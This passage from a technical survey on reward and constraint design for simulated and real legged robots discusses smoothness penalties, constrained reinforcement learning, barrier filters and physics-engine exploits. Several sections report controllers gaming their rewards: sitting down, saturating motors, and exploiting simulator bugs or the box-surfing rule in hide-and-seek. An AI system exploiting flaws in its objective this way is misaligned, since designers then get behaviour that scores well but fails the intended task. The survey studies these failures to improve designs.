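Training *InfCoiL*'s planner raised the share of tasks completed from 73.4% to 77.2%, and a further round of controller training raised it to 81.2%. These comparisons test the whole training method, so they do not show how much averaging contributed. Averaging also does not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. Zou and colleagues had to drop a term for realistic contact between hands and object while the planner and controller adapted to each other, because it had encouraged motions that barely touched the object.

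### Smooth motion and good-looking motion

A robot that walks without falling may still move in a way that would wear out a real machine. Fu and colleagues tried to correct this with two additions to an existing walking reward. The first is a score for how the movement looks, given by a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images. The second is a module that compares training records every 2.5 million steps and changes a penalty if progress has stalled or stability has dropped. For example, it might increase the penalty for using the knee motors. The team measured smoothness by the mean acceleration of the joints, where lower values are smoother.

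The appearance score is another offset to the reward. Every 200,000 training steps, GPT-4o rates a 0.4 s clip from 0 to 10. The program smooths and rescales the rating, then adds it to the reward at every step until the next rating. A rating of 6 adds 0.05 points to each step whatever the robot is doing, so the score can only change how valuable survival is, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. In an early trial with a higher weight on the score, GPT-4o gave near-zero ratings to robots that were still falling, which would have subtracted about 0.4 points per step, and the controller ended up sitting down.

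Used alone, the appearance score raised joint acceleration by 136%, while the correction module alone reduced it by 29.8%. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that the two goals conflict. But the score is the same for every movement, so it cannot have rewarded jerky movements directly. The increase must have another cause, such as the changed value of staying upright. In the full system, varying the score's weight fourfold made no measurable difference.

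In a separate test of whether such models favour jerky motion, four models each rated about 100 clips. All four tended to give higher scores to clips with higher joint acceleration, with correlations ranging from 0.49 to 0.82 and a mean of 0.66. Fu and colleagues suggest that large, energetic movements look confident, while smooth, small ones look stiff.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clips came from two controllers, one smoother than the other. If the models preferred the jerkier controller for another reason, such as its posture, a correlation with acceleration would still appear. In another of the paper's experiments, controllers trained for an upright torso and symmetrical arm swing had about five to six times the joint acceleration of *PhySA* but received similar ratings (4.81 to 5.02, against 4.92), which is evidence against a preference for jerkiness. Appearance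 ratings therefore seem a poor substitute for measuring smoothness, but it is less certain that the models favour jerkiness itself.

The main result comes from one long training run, in which *PhySA* reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with Prompt2Policy, the method it builds on. When Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three new runs of each method, the reduction was 7.2%, which chance could easily explain ($p = 0.45$). Even in the long training run, episodes averaged only 124 steps, or 1.9 s. Compared with the other three methods in the earlier table, *PhySA* reduced acceleration by 26% to 32%, but its robots stayed up for much less time.

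The controller also achieved its smoothness in an unexpected way, by moving a few joints and holding the rest almost still. Total torque rose by 6%, while joint speed fell by 35%. In a related test, commands averaged 0.384 in magnitude out of a possible 0.4, and Fu and colleagues report a "saturation rate" of 92.8%, presumably the share of commands at or near their limits. A motor that pushes constantly at full strength is perfectly smooth by this measure, much like the cylinder's jets when they stayed at their limits.

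The improvement did not carry over to other simulators or robots. In IsaacLab, a different simulator, the reduction was 2.2%, and multiplying the smoothness penalty by 50 or 60 did not increase it. On the G1 robot, the reduction was 1.7% after the height threshold was corrected, and none of 38 combinations of settings came close to the original result. None of these averages differed reliably from zero.

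Fu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the simulator's internal time step, the interval at which it calculates motion between the controller's commands. When they retrained in the original simulator with a coarser internal step, measured joint acceleration rose almost fivefold, although the controller still acted equally often. They attribute this to sudden forces at foot contact that finer steps had smoothed out. A fivefold rise makes a penalty on squared acceleration, like the one in *RuN*, 25 times as large. The weight of such a penalty therefore means little unless the time step is known, and errors in the simulator's integration can also create exploits.

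### Penalties on effort and action change

The most common remedy for jerky motion is to add penalties to the reward at each step. *RuN* penalises energy use, joint acceleration and the squared change in the action between consecutive steps, among other things. The penalty on action changes has a weight of 0.04, so a change of length 5 in the action vector subtracts 1 point from the reward, which cancels the survival bonus for that step.

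*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) compares penalties of different strengths with other methods for making simulated characters move smoothly. Lower figures mean smoother actions:

| Method | Walking | A more demanding motion |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.0031 | 0.148 |
| Penalty on action change, weight 0.01 | 0.0032 | 0.068 |
| Penalty on action change, weight 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.031 |
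| Penalty on action change, weight 1 | 0.0015 | No result |
| Limit on the network's sensitivity (Lipschitz) | 0.0040 | 0.195 |
| Penalty on the network's sensitivity (Jacobian) | 0.0014 | 0.042 |
| The same penalty with a simpler type of policy | 0.0016 | 0.061 |

The weight of 0.01 more than halved the figure for the demanding motion but had no effect on walking. A weight of 1 worked best of the three for walking, but the paper gives no result for it on the demanding motion, perhaps because the controller failed to learn. So designers have to tune the penalty for each task.

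These penalties also discourage movement. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small robot to keep its balance while a person controls its arms. When the robot's centre of mass shifted slightly, the penalties on movement could lead the controller to stay in a poor stance instead of adjusting the robot's feet. The paper adds a penalty on foot tilt to discourage staying in that stance.

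A penalty on action change does not apply to a motor that pushes steadily at its limit or a joint that stays at the end of its range, as the waist of Bora's humanoid did. The humanoid reward reproduced in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) has a separate penalty that applies once a joint passes 98% of its range. Designers can also impose such limits as constraints instead of including them in the reward, as some do for legged robots.

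### Imitating recorded motion

A designer can reward the robot for moving like a recorded person instead of listing everything that makes a gait bad. In DeepMimic (Peng et al., 2018), the controller earns reward at each time step for matching the pose and speed of a reference recording at that moment. This specifies the style closely but ties the robot to the timing of the recording.

Adversarial Motion Priors, which Peng and colleagues published in 2021, relaxes that requirement. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell short transitions in the recordings from those the controller produces. The controller earns more when the discriminator rates its transitions as similar to recorded ones, so it can combine movements from different recordings to suit the task. This style reward is never negative, so it also accumulates for as long as the episode lasts, and if the recordings included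 someone standing, the robot could earn it without walking.

*T-GMP* (2026) uses this kind of style reward for humanoids on varied terrain. It still rewards following a commanded speed and penalizes rough motion, but reports that the style reward makes training much less sensitive to the weights on these terms. That would address the tuning problem above, although it moves some of the designer's work from choosing weights to choosing recordings.

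Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *PARC* that controllers trained without reference motion tend to move unnaturally, but that there are few recordings of people crossing difficult terrain. They train a network on a small collection of recordings to generate motions for new terrain. These motions often contain errors, such as feet that float or slide. A controller then imitates them in a physics simulator, and the simulated versions are added to the collection before the next round of training. This removes many physically impossible movements, but only to the extent that the simulator's physics is correct.

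Imitation therefore limits some of the controller's freedom to find better ways of moving. It also depends on the robot being able to perform the recorded motion, and Bora's humanoid could not perform the leg lift.

### Limits on the network

Designers can also restrict how sharply the controller's commands respond to its observations. A function is *Lipschitz continuous* if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. As *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) explains, most methods build on two versions of this idea:

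$$\|\pi(s_{t+1}) - \pi(s_t)\| \le K_T \qquad\qquad \|\pi(\tilde{s}_t) - \pi(s_t)\| \le K_S\,\|\tilde{s}_t - s_t\|$$

The first, called *temporal smoothness*, limits how much the command changes from one step to the next. The second, *spatial smoothness*, compares the command in the present state $s_t$ with the command in a similar state $\tilde{s}_t$. CAPS chooses the similar state by adding random noise to the present state, L2C2 picks a point based on the change to the next state, and ASAP uses the states that the simulator is likely to produce.

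*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that temporal smoothness directly governs oscillating commands when sensors are noise-free. With noisy sensors, a controller also needs spatial smoothness, or its commands will follow the noise.

Training usually encourages these properties through a separate term in the network's loss. This term is not part of the return, so the robot cannot reduce it by ending the episode early, but training still has to balance it against the reward. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes the main drawback as a loss of expressiveness. A network that responds gently everywhere may be unable to react sharply when a foot slips. Several methods try to limit this loss by varying the amount of smoothing from state to state.

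The results also vary widely between methods. In the comparison above, both motions were rougher with the Lipschitz limit than with no smoothing. For walking, a penalty on the *Jacobian*, which measures how much each command changes with each input, worked about as well as the strongest reward penalty. But it made an ordinary network slow to train, so the paper proposes a simpler type of policy.

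### Shorter rewards

Reward functions for walking often have more than 20 terms because designers added one for each fault. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, use fewer than 10 for the Unitree G1 and another humanoid, the Booster T1. These terms reward following a commanded speed, lifting the feet properly and staying up, and penalise extreme poses, a tilted torso, badly placed feet and rapid changes in the action. Controllers trained this way coped with rough ground and pushes in simulation, and some also ran on real robots.

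Two features of the set-up reduce the incentive to stand still or fall early. The robot has to follow a commanded speed, so it loses reward by standing still unless the command is zero, which happens 20% of the time. The penalties also start small and grow as episodes become longer, so a robot that still falls after a few steps has little to gain by ending the episode to avoid them.

Seo and colleagues found that a discount factor of 0.97 worked better than 0.99 for matching a target speed, while 0.99 worked better for imitating whole-body movements such as dancing. The lower value shortens the horizon from about 100 steps to 33. It also cuts the penalty for falling implied by the survival bonus to a third, although they did not test whether this contributed to the result.

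A reward with few terms is easier to tune but gives the designer less control over how the robot moves. Seo and colleagues say they do not aim to enforce a particular style. Their experiments show that a few terms can be enough, but because they compare learning algorithms, they do not show how a short reward compares with a well-tuned long one.

Even when the reward is short, the rules for ending an episode can exclude workable gaits. Seo and colleagues end the episode when any part of the body other than the feet touches the ground. Dharna and colleagues note that ending episodes after a fall makes learning easier but excludes other solutions that work. In an experiment they describe, Batra and colleagues (2024) searched for new gaits regardless of their initial scores and produced a humanoid that walked without using its feet.

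## Legged robots with limits at every step or on average

Effort penalties on simulated walkers often had little effect, because a robot could make up the lost reward by moving faster. When a penalty is part of the reward, training favours the penalised behaviour whenever it gains more reward than the penalty removes. A designer usually wants a motor's torque limit to hold however much reward the robot could gain by exceeding it. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps such limits separate from the reward, but many of them apply to an average, which can still permit a short, damaging violation.

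### How task reward outbids a penalty

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to trot forward at more than 1 m/s. When they rewarded only speed and low torque, parts of the body other than the feet often made contact, the feet slipped, and the robot did not trot. They then added a penalty for each fault and retrained after every change. This table gives some of their nine attempts, followed by the result with constraints instead of penalties:

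| Change | Speed reward | Unwanted contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Mismatch with trot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 0.94 | 32% | 1.10 | 50% |
| Contact penalty, weight 1 | 0.95 | 21% | 0.96 | 52% |
| Contact penalty, weight 10,000 | 0.96 | 0% | 1.23 | 49% |
| Slip penalty added, weight 10,000 | 0.78 | 0% | 0.05 | 50% |
| Slip penalty reduced to 1,000 | 0.92 | 0% | 0.09 | 50% |
| Gait penalty added, weight 10,000 | 0.87 | 0% | 0.12 | 3% |
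| Three constraints, no penalties | 0.92 | 0% | 0.09 | 2.4% |

The contact penalty was too weak at first, and the slip penalty then cut the speed reward by about a fifth. Adding the gait penalty made slipping worse again, although the slip penalty had not changed. Only the relative size of the terms matters in a sum, so each new term changes the effect of the others.

The constrained version took three rounds of training instead of nine. That comparison is weak, because the number of rounds depends on the engineer's first guesses, which started at 1 and rose a hundredfold at a time. A test on a second robot is more informative. Kim and colleagues tuned a reward with 12 terms for a robot called Raibo and reused it on Anymal C, which weighs twice as much. The penalty for unusual joint positions was now too small relative to the other terms, so the robot held its hips far from their normal angles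 and followed speed commands poorly. With constraints, both walking style and accuracy carried over.

### A bound on cost, and the price that enforces it

A constrained problem has a separate *cost* $c_t$ at each step, such as the amount by which a torque exceeds its limit. The designer asks for the highest return among the policies whose expected cost stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

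The classical way to solve this introduces a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost. The training program raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above $d$ and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is below $d$. With $\lambda$ fixed, this would be an ordinary penalty, but here the designer sets the limit $d$ and the program adjusts $\lambda$ to meet it.

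Suppose a constrained quantity has a limit of 5. A careful gait earns a task reward of 60 and scores 0 on that quantity, while a rough gait earns 100 and scores 20. With a penalty weight of 1, the rough gait still leads by 80 to 60, and it falls behind only when the weight exceeds 2. If the designer later doubles the task reward, the weight has to exceed 4. A fixed weight of 3 would then fail, but a Lagrange multiplier would rise until the rough gait no longer had the advantage.

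The same example shows why training can be unsteady. When the Lagrange multiplier rises just above 2, the robot switches to the careful gait. Its constraint cost then drops below the limit, so the multiplier falls and the rough gait returns. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that the Lagrangian method ensures safety once the policy has converged but does not guarantee that policies are safe during training.

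The best policy under this limit is a mixture that uses the rough gait in a quarter of episodes, with an average cost of exactly 5 and a return of 70. The constraint as written permits this, even though the cost in those episodes is four times the limit.

### What a budget permits

A limit on a total or an average is a *budget*, which the controller can use unevenly. If a designer allows an average torque excess of 1 N m over 1,000 steps, the controller may exceed the motor's limit by 1 N m at every step, or by 100 N m for 10 steps and not at all in the other 990. At 50 steps per second, those 10 steps last 0.2 s, which is long enough to break a gearbox.

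A *per-step constraint* requires $c_t \le 0$ at every $t$, or equivalently that the largest violation in the episode is zero. Many papers on legged robots use something in between. They set the cost to 1 at any step with a violation and 0 otherwise, then limit the share of steps with a violation:

| Limit | 1 N m too much for 1,000 steps | 100 N m too much for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess of at most 1 N m | Permitted | Permitted |
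| Excess on at most 2.5% of steps | Forbidden | Permitted |
| No excess at any step | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Counting violations here rules out the milder case and permits the one that breaks the gearbox, because a count ignores size.

Training programs usually convert such a limit into a discounted budget by dividing it by $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a rate of 2.5% becomes a budget of 2.5. Kim and colleagues do this. *LOCU* (2026), a method for handling several constraints at once, also does it when training the walking robots Cassie and Laikago. Designers may therefore describe a limit as applying at each step even though the program trains on a budget.

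### Eleven constraints on seven robots

For their main experiments, Kim and colleagues kept only three reward terms, for following a commanded velocity, using little torque and changing commands smoothly. They turned everything else into 11 constraints. Six are based on counts of violations involving joint angles, joint speeds, joint torques, body contact, the height and tilt of the body, and the timing of footsteps. The other five set limits on average unwanted body motion, foot slip, foot clearance, foot height and asymmetry.

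The constraints enter training through a logarithmic barrier. The program maximises

$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\bigl(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\bigr)$$

where $t$ sets how sharply the barrier acts. The logarithm falls without limit as a cost approaches its budget. Its slope works like a multiplier of $1/\bigl(t\,(d_k - J_{C_k})\bigr)$, so with $t = 100$ the price of a unit of cost is 0.02 when half a unit of budget remains and 1 when a hundredth remains. An untrained robot exceeds most of its budgets, which would leave the logarithm undefined. The program therefore starts from whatever the current policy costs, plus a small margin, and tightens the limit as the policy improves.

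The team trained seven robots in simulation, six four-legged ones and the two-legged Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. Between robots, they changed one reward coefficient and adjusted some limits for size and shape. All seven met their constraints. The torque cost was at most 0.004 and the joint-angle cost at most 0.019, against a limit of 0.025 for each.

These results depend on the barrier's settings. When $t$ was ten times as large, unwanted body motion reached 0.45, exceeding the limit of 0.35. When $t$ was a tenth as large, the robot met every limit by a wide margin but followed its commands less well.

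The team also ran controllers on two real robots without further training. They recorded about 25 minutes of data from Raibo on outdoor routes, where the costs were 0.007 for joint angles, 0.001 for joint speeds and 0.002 for torques, all well below the limit of 0.025. This is good evidence that the constraints carried over from simulation. However, each joint outside its range adds only 1/12 to the cost, so a torque cost of 0.002 could mean that all 12 joints exceeded their limits together 0.2% of the time, or that one joint at a time did so 2.4% of the time. The cost limit would permit a single joint to be out of range on 30% of steps.

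### Violations that take away future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, use a simpler method, Constraints as Terminations. Each violation produces a probability that the robot loses all its reward from that step on:

$$p_t = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\left(\frac{\max(0, c_i)}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the excess over limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is roughly the largest excess in recent training data, and $p_i^{\max}$ sets how severe the constraint is. The program multiplies the current reward and all later ones by $1 - p_t$, without stopping or restarting the simulation.

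Suppose the torque limit is 3 N m, the largest recent excess is 2 N m and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25. A torque of 4 N m then gives $p_t = 0.125$. If the robot earns 1 point per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, its return is about 100, and one such step lowers it by 12.5 points. Applying this torque at every step would reduce the return to about 6.5 and in effect shorten the optimisation horizon from 100 steps to between 7 and 8.

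The loss is a share of future reward, so it grows with the task reward, and doubling that reward does not make violations more worthwhile. In this example, however, the robot still gains from a single violation if it raises the later return by more than 14%. The formula also counts only the largest violation at each step, so if torque already sets $p_t$ to 0.2, a speed violation worth 0.15 at the same step adds nothing. The method assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise the robot could gain by losing future reward, much as the G1 humanoid lost less by falling.

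Chane-Sane and colleagues applied more than 60 constraint terms to Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. They treated collisions and hard foot impacts as severe, with $p_i^{\max} = 1$. For the rest, including the 3 N m torque limit, $p_i^{\max}$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When every constraint was severe from the start, the robot learned nothing, presumably because an untrained robot always violates some constraint and so earns no reward.

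In simulation on flat ground, the trained controllers exceeded the torque limit at one or more joints 0.5% of the time. Controllers trained with a rival method, P3O, did so 8% of the time and earned less reward. The comparison is slightly uneven because the team had to turn two of the constraints into rewards to get their version of P3O to learn.

They then ran the controllers on a real Solo-12, over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. Each figure comes from four training runs, with 10 attempts per obstacle for each:

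| How training treated speed and style | Success, all obstacles | Time over torque limit | Success, platform | Time over torque limit, platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% | 77.5% | 1.1% |
| Speed as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 3.4% |
| Style limits on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% | 17.5% | 5.4% |

With speed as a reward, the robot often would not climb the stairs sideways and succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. Turning the speed command into a constraint raised this to 85%, but the robot moved less carefully, so constraints can compete with each other much as reward terms do. The controllers in the last row had a constraint that was wrong for the situation, because a robot cannot climb a platform properly while keeping its body level. They failed more often and strained their motors more than the other two versions, which applied the style limits only on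 flat ground.

Later work has kept the idea but changed what designers constrain. *LoComposition* (2026) goes furthest in separating limits from preferences. It uses constraints only for the operational limits of a four-legged robot, while an energy term in the reward shapes the gait. The trained controller adapts the gait to the terrain and runs on the physical robot without further training. This design avoids the conflict between style and climbing but gives designers less control over the gait.

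*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) argues that terminations suit large sets of constraints better than earlier methods, which need a separate estimate of future cost for each constraint and become unstable as the set grows. Kim and colleagues had partly solved this problem by using one network to estimate all the costs, which cut the number of parameters from 1 million to 0.1 million for 10 constraints.

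### A guarantee for each update

Low violation rates in tests do not prove that the next policy will also respect its limits. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give a bound that holds throughout training. Their method changes the policy a little at a time, keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, below $\delta$. Within that range it picks the policy with the best estimated return whose estimated cost is within the limit. The new policy then satisfies

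$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$\epsilon$ is the largest change, up or down, in expected future cost from any state if the new policy chooses the next action and the old policy chooses all later actions.

The bound weakens quickly as the horizon grows. Suppose each step has a cost of 0 or 1, with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the total cost can exceed the limit by up to 1.3, and the largest possible total is 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted excess is 140, but the largest possible total is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Keeping the excess below 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$ would require a $\delta$ of about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, and training would make almost no progress. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that an update with a full theoretical guarantee takes steps that are too small in practice.

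The theorem also assumes that each update is solved exactly using the true expected costs under the current policy, whereas the practical algorithm uses samples and approximations. A permitted update must exist too, but there may be no acceptable policy nearby if the current one is already far over its limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) handles this by first updating the policy to increase reward, then projecting it back towards the permitted set.

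Even a perfect update guarantees only that the cost averaged over episodes stays within a budget. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead limits how often an episode's total cost may exceed a threshold. This can rule out the mixture that uses a rough gait in every fourth episode, but still allows a 0.2 s torque spike in an episode whose total cost is acceptable. Both methods bound the cost in the training environment, so if that is a simulator, the guarantee covers only the simulated robot.

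### Torques that muscles could produce

A program can guarantee that some limits hold at every step by altering the command. In *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation*, Jiang, Van Wouwe and colleagues (2019) did this for simulated people. Simulators usually give each joint a fixed torque range, but the torque a real person can produce depends on posture, joint speed and what neighbouring joints are doing, since many muscles cross more than one joint.

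The team used a detailed muscle model to find, for a million combinations of posture, speed and torque, the smallest correction that would make the torque possible. They then trained a network $R$ to predict that correction. When a policy asks for torque $\tau$, the simulator applies

$$\tau - R(q, \dot q, \tau)$$

where $q$ and $\dot q$ are the joints' angles and speeds. If muscles could produce the requested torque, the correction is zero.

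They tested the limits on a jump from a crouch, planned by trajectory optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. With a fixed limit of 200 N m per joint, the figure bent its knees and ankles deeply to gain a longer push and reached a height of 1.6 m. It never exceeded the fixed limit, but that limit was too high for a bent knee. In one of the deeply bent poses, its knee produced 163 N m, while the nearest combination of torques that muscles could deliver had only 102 N m at the knee. With the learned limits, the figure reached 1.26 m, close to the 1.27 m of the full muscle model.

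The team also trained walking and running policies with reinforcement learning. Under fixed limits, the walking figure made rapid ankle movements that needed unnaturally large torques, and the running policy learned to hop at high frequency instead. Under the learned limits, the same reward produced a run. A small penalty in the reward on the size of the correction also helped learning, perhaps because it discouraged the policy from requesting impossible torques and relying on the simulator to reduce them.

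The limits are only as accurate as the muscle model they come from. Jiang and colleagues ignore tendon stretch and the time muscles take to respond, about 10 ms to switch on and 40 ms to switch off, so the simulated torque can still change faster than torque from real muscles.

Clipping works because the controller commands torque. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) notes that designers can build torque limits into a simulator but cannot do the same for the force of the ground on a foot, which results from the whole motion. It instead uses terminations to discourage excessive ground forces.

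### A barrier at every step

To limit a consequence at every step, the program has to predict it. A *control barrier function* $h(s)$ is a number for each state that is zero or positive in a chosen safe set and negative outside it. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to the logarithmic barrier, which acts on average cost during training. In discrete time, an action is permitted if the next state satisfies

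$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

A smaller $\alpha$ makes the system approach the edge of the safe set more slowly.

The guarantee follows by induction. The system starts in the safe set, so $h(s_0) \ge 0$. If $h(s_t) \ge 0$ at some step, the inequality gives $h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)h(s_t) \ge 0$, so the next state is safe too. The system therefore stays in the safe set at every step, whatever the reward, as long as the controller takes only permitted actions.

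Take the cart from the grid-world discussion, which can brake at 5 m/s², and put a wall at a distance $x$ ahead of it. If the cart moves at speed $v$, a suitable function is the distance left over after braking:

$$h = x - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5}$$

At 1 m/s and 0.1 m from the wall, $h = 0$. Braking fully for one time step of 0.02 s keeps $h$ at zero, but coasting would lower it to −0.02 m, so the cart has to brake. Full braking never lowers $h$, so a permitted action always exists.

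A learned policy can propose any action, and a filter then replaces it with the nearest permitted one. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, describe such a filter for limits that are linear in the action:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \|a - \tilde a\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad G a \le b$$

The policy proposes $\tilde a$, and $G$ and $b$ describe the actions permitted in the current state. This problem is small enough to solve at every step.

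The filter evaluates actions using a predicted next state, so it can fail when the model is wrong. If the cart's brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the filter still starts braking only 0.1 m from the wall, and the cart hits the wall at 0.45 m/s. A designer who knows that the predicted $h$ is never wrong by more than $e$ can require the prediction to be at least $(1-\alpha)h(s_t) + e$, which restores the induction. This makes the controller more conservative, and the proof holds only if the bound $e$ is correct. For a walking robot, friction and contact forces make such a bound hard to establish.

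*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a model-based layer that applies hard and soft constraints to a robot's motion. Tests on a six-legged robot on stairs and snow-covered slopes suggest that the approach tolerates some error. But a hard constraint against slipping can still fail if the robot's estimate of the friction under its feet is wrong.

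Pham and colleagues do without a model by learning $G$ and $b$ from examples of actions that led to failure and actions from which the system could recover. In simulated collision-avoidance tasks, this gave higher rewards after fewer rounds of training. But the learned limits can be wrong in states unlike the examples, so the proof does not apply to them.

The induction also fails if the system reaches a state where every action breaks the inequality. Suppose the designer of the cart had chosen $h = x$, the distance to the wall, with $\alpha = 1$. At 1 m/s and 20 mm from the wall, the cart moves 19 mm under full braking, so the filter permits it. At the next step the cart is still travelling at 0.9 m/s and would move another 17 mm under full braking, but only 1 mm is left. The mistake happened several steps earlier, when the filter let the cart get so close at that speed. A valid barrier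 function has to account for everything the actuators will have to do later, which is easy for a cart but hard for a robot with 12 joints and changing footholds.

Limits can also conflict. If a stumbling Solo-12 needs 4 N m at the knee to stay upright, a torque limit of 3 N m and a ban on falling cannot both hold. The filter's optimisation problem then has no solution, and the robot needs a rule for which limit to break. Designers often make one constraint soft, which again penalises violations instead of forbidding them.

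## Virtual creatures and vehicles that exploit errors in a physics engine

A safety filter that uses a faulty model can let a cart hit a wall, but only if the cart happens to reach a state where the error matters. Training makes reaching such a state more likely, because it searches for whatever scores highest. A *physics engine*, the program that calculates how simulated bodies move, contains many approximations that this search can find.

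### Creatures that twitched and popped into the air

Well-known examples come from evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of designs and build the next generation from altered copies of the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers who use these algorithms. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks setting the torques at their joints.

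When Sims tried to evolve swimmers, some creatures twitched small body parts very fast, and errors in the simulator's arithmetic drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he tried to evolve jumpers, some knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims fixed these faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that did not break the laws of physics.

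The creatures were evolved rather than trained by reinforcement learning, and no algorithm worked out which actions had earned the score. They are relevant here because each received one score for its whole lifetime, with no check on how it had earned it. For walking creatures, the score was average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Rewarding speed at every step would not have prevented exploits, because the rewards would add up to the average speed times the number of steps and so rank the creatures in the same order.

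Sims's walking creatures were scored on speed, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, some with a somersault to carry them further. Real towers also fall, so this exploit didn't need an error in the physics, and a more accurate simulation would not have stopped it. To prevent it, Sims let each creature settle before the program started measuring its speed.

### How a time step creates energy

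A physics engine calculates motion in small time steps. Sims's simulator used a simple Euler method, which in its explicit form assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant during each step. This assumption is nearly true for slow motion but badly wrong for fast motion.

A frictionless spring shows the effect. Its acceleration is $-\omega^2 x$, where $x$ is the displacement and $\omega$ the frequency in radians per second. With a time step $h$, explicit Euler calculates the next displacement and velocity as

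$$x' = x + hv \qquad\qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x$$

The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac12(v^2 + \omega^2x^2)$. After one step it becomes

$$E' = \tfrac12\left[(v - h\omega^2x)^2 + \omega^2(x + hv)^2\right] = (1 + \omega^2h^2)\,E$$

because the terms containing $xv$ cancel. A real frictionless spring would keep the same energy, but the simulated one gains some at every step.

With a time step of 1 ms, a spring that swings once per second gains about 4% in energy over one second, while a spring that swings ten times per second ends up with 51 times its initial energy.

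This helps explain why the swimmers twitched small parts. The energy grows at a rate of roughly $\omega^2h$ per second, and for a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, $\omega^2 = k/m$. Making the moving part 100 times lighter therefore makes its energy grow about 100 times as fast. The creatures' joints were not simple springs, and the water would have absorbed some of the energy, but the error is still largest for light parts that move quickly.

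In a later experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The force that pushed these cells out again made the robots vibrate and drift along.

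If this force acts like a spring and a cell moves downwards at 1 m/s, the cell can sink 10 mm in a 10 ms step but only 1 mm in a 1 ms step. The energy of a compressed spring grows with the square of the distance, so the longer step can create 100 times as much energy. The researchers increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum size of the robots and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

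### Surfing on a box

Some errors come from the rules that designers add to a physics engine. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. At each step after a preparation phase, the hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward.

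The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then locked the ramps at the edge of the play area before building their shelter. After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

A person standing on a box cannot drag it along by pulling on it, because their feet push it back as hard as their hands pull it forward. In the game, an agent's movement command applied a force to the agent even when it was not touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held it could move the box too. A rule that agents can push themselves along only while touching the ground would have prevented this, but smaller time steps would not.

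A reward at every step did not prevent surfing either, because surfing brought the seekers to positions where they could get more reward at later steps. The reward also included a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18 m square. A hider gains only 2 points per step by being hidden instead of seen, so it loses more than it gains while the penalty applies. But the seekers surfed inside the square, where the penalty had no effect.

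The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter. Teams of one or two often ran out of time to do this. Competition therefore made the exploit less useful without correcting the rule that allowed it. Baker and colleagues also mention agents that exploited inaccuracies in the physics simulation itself.

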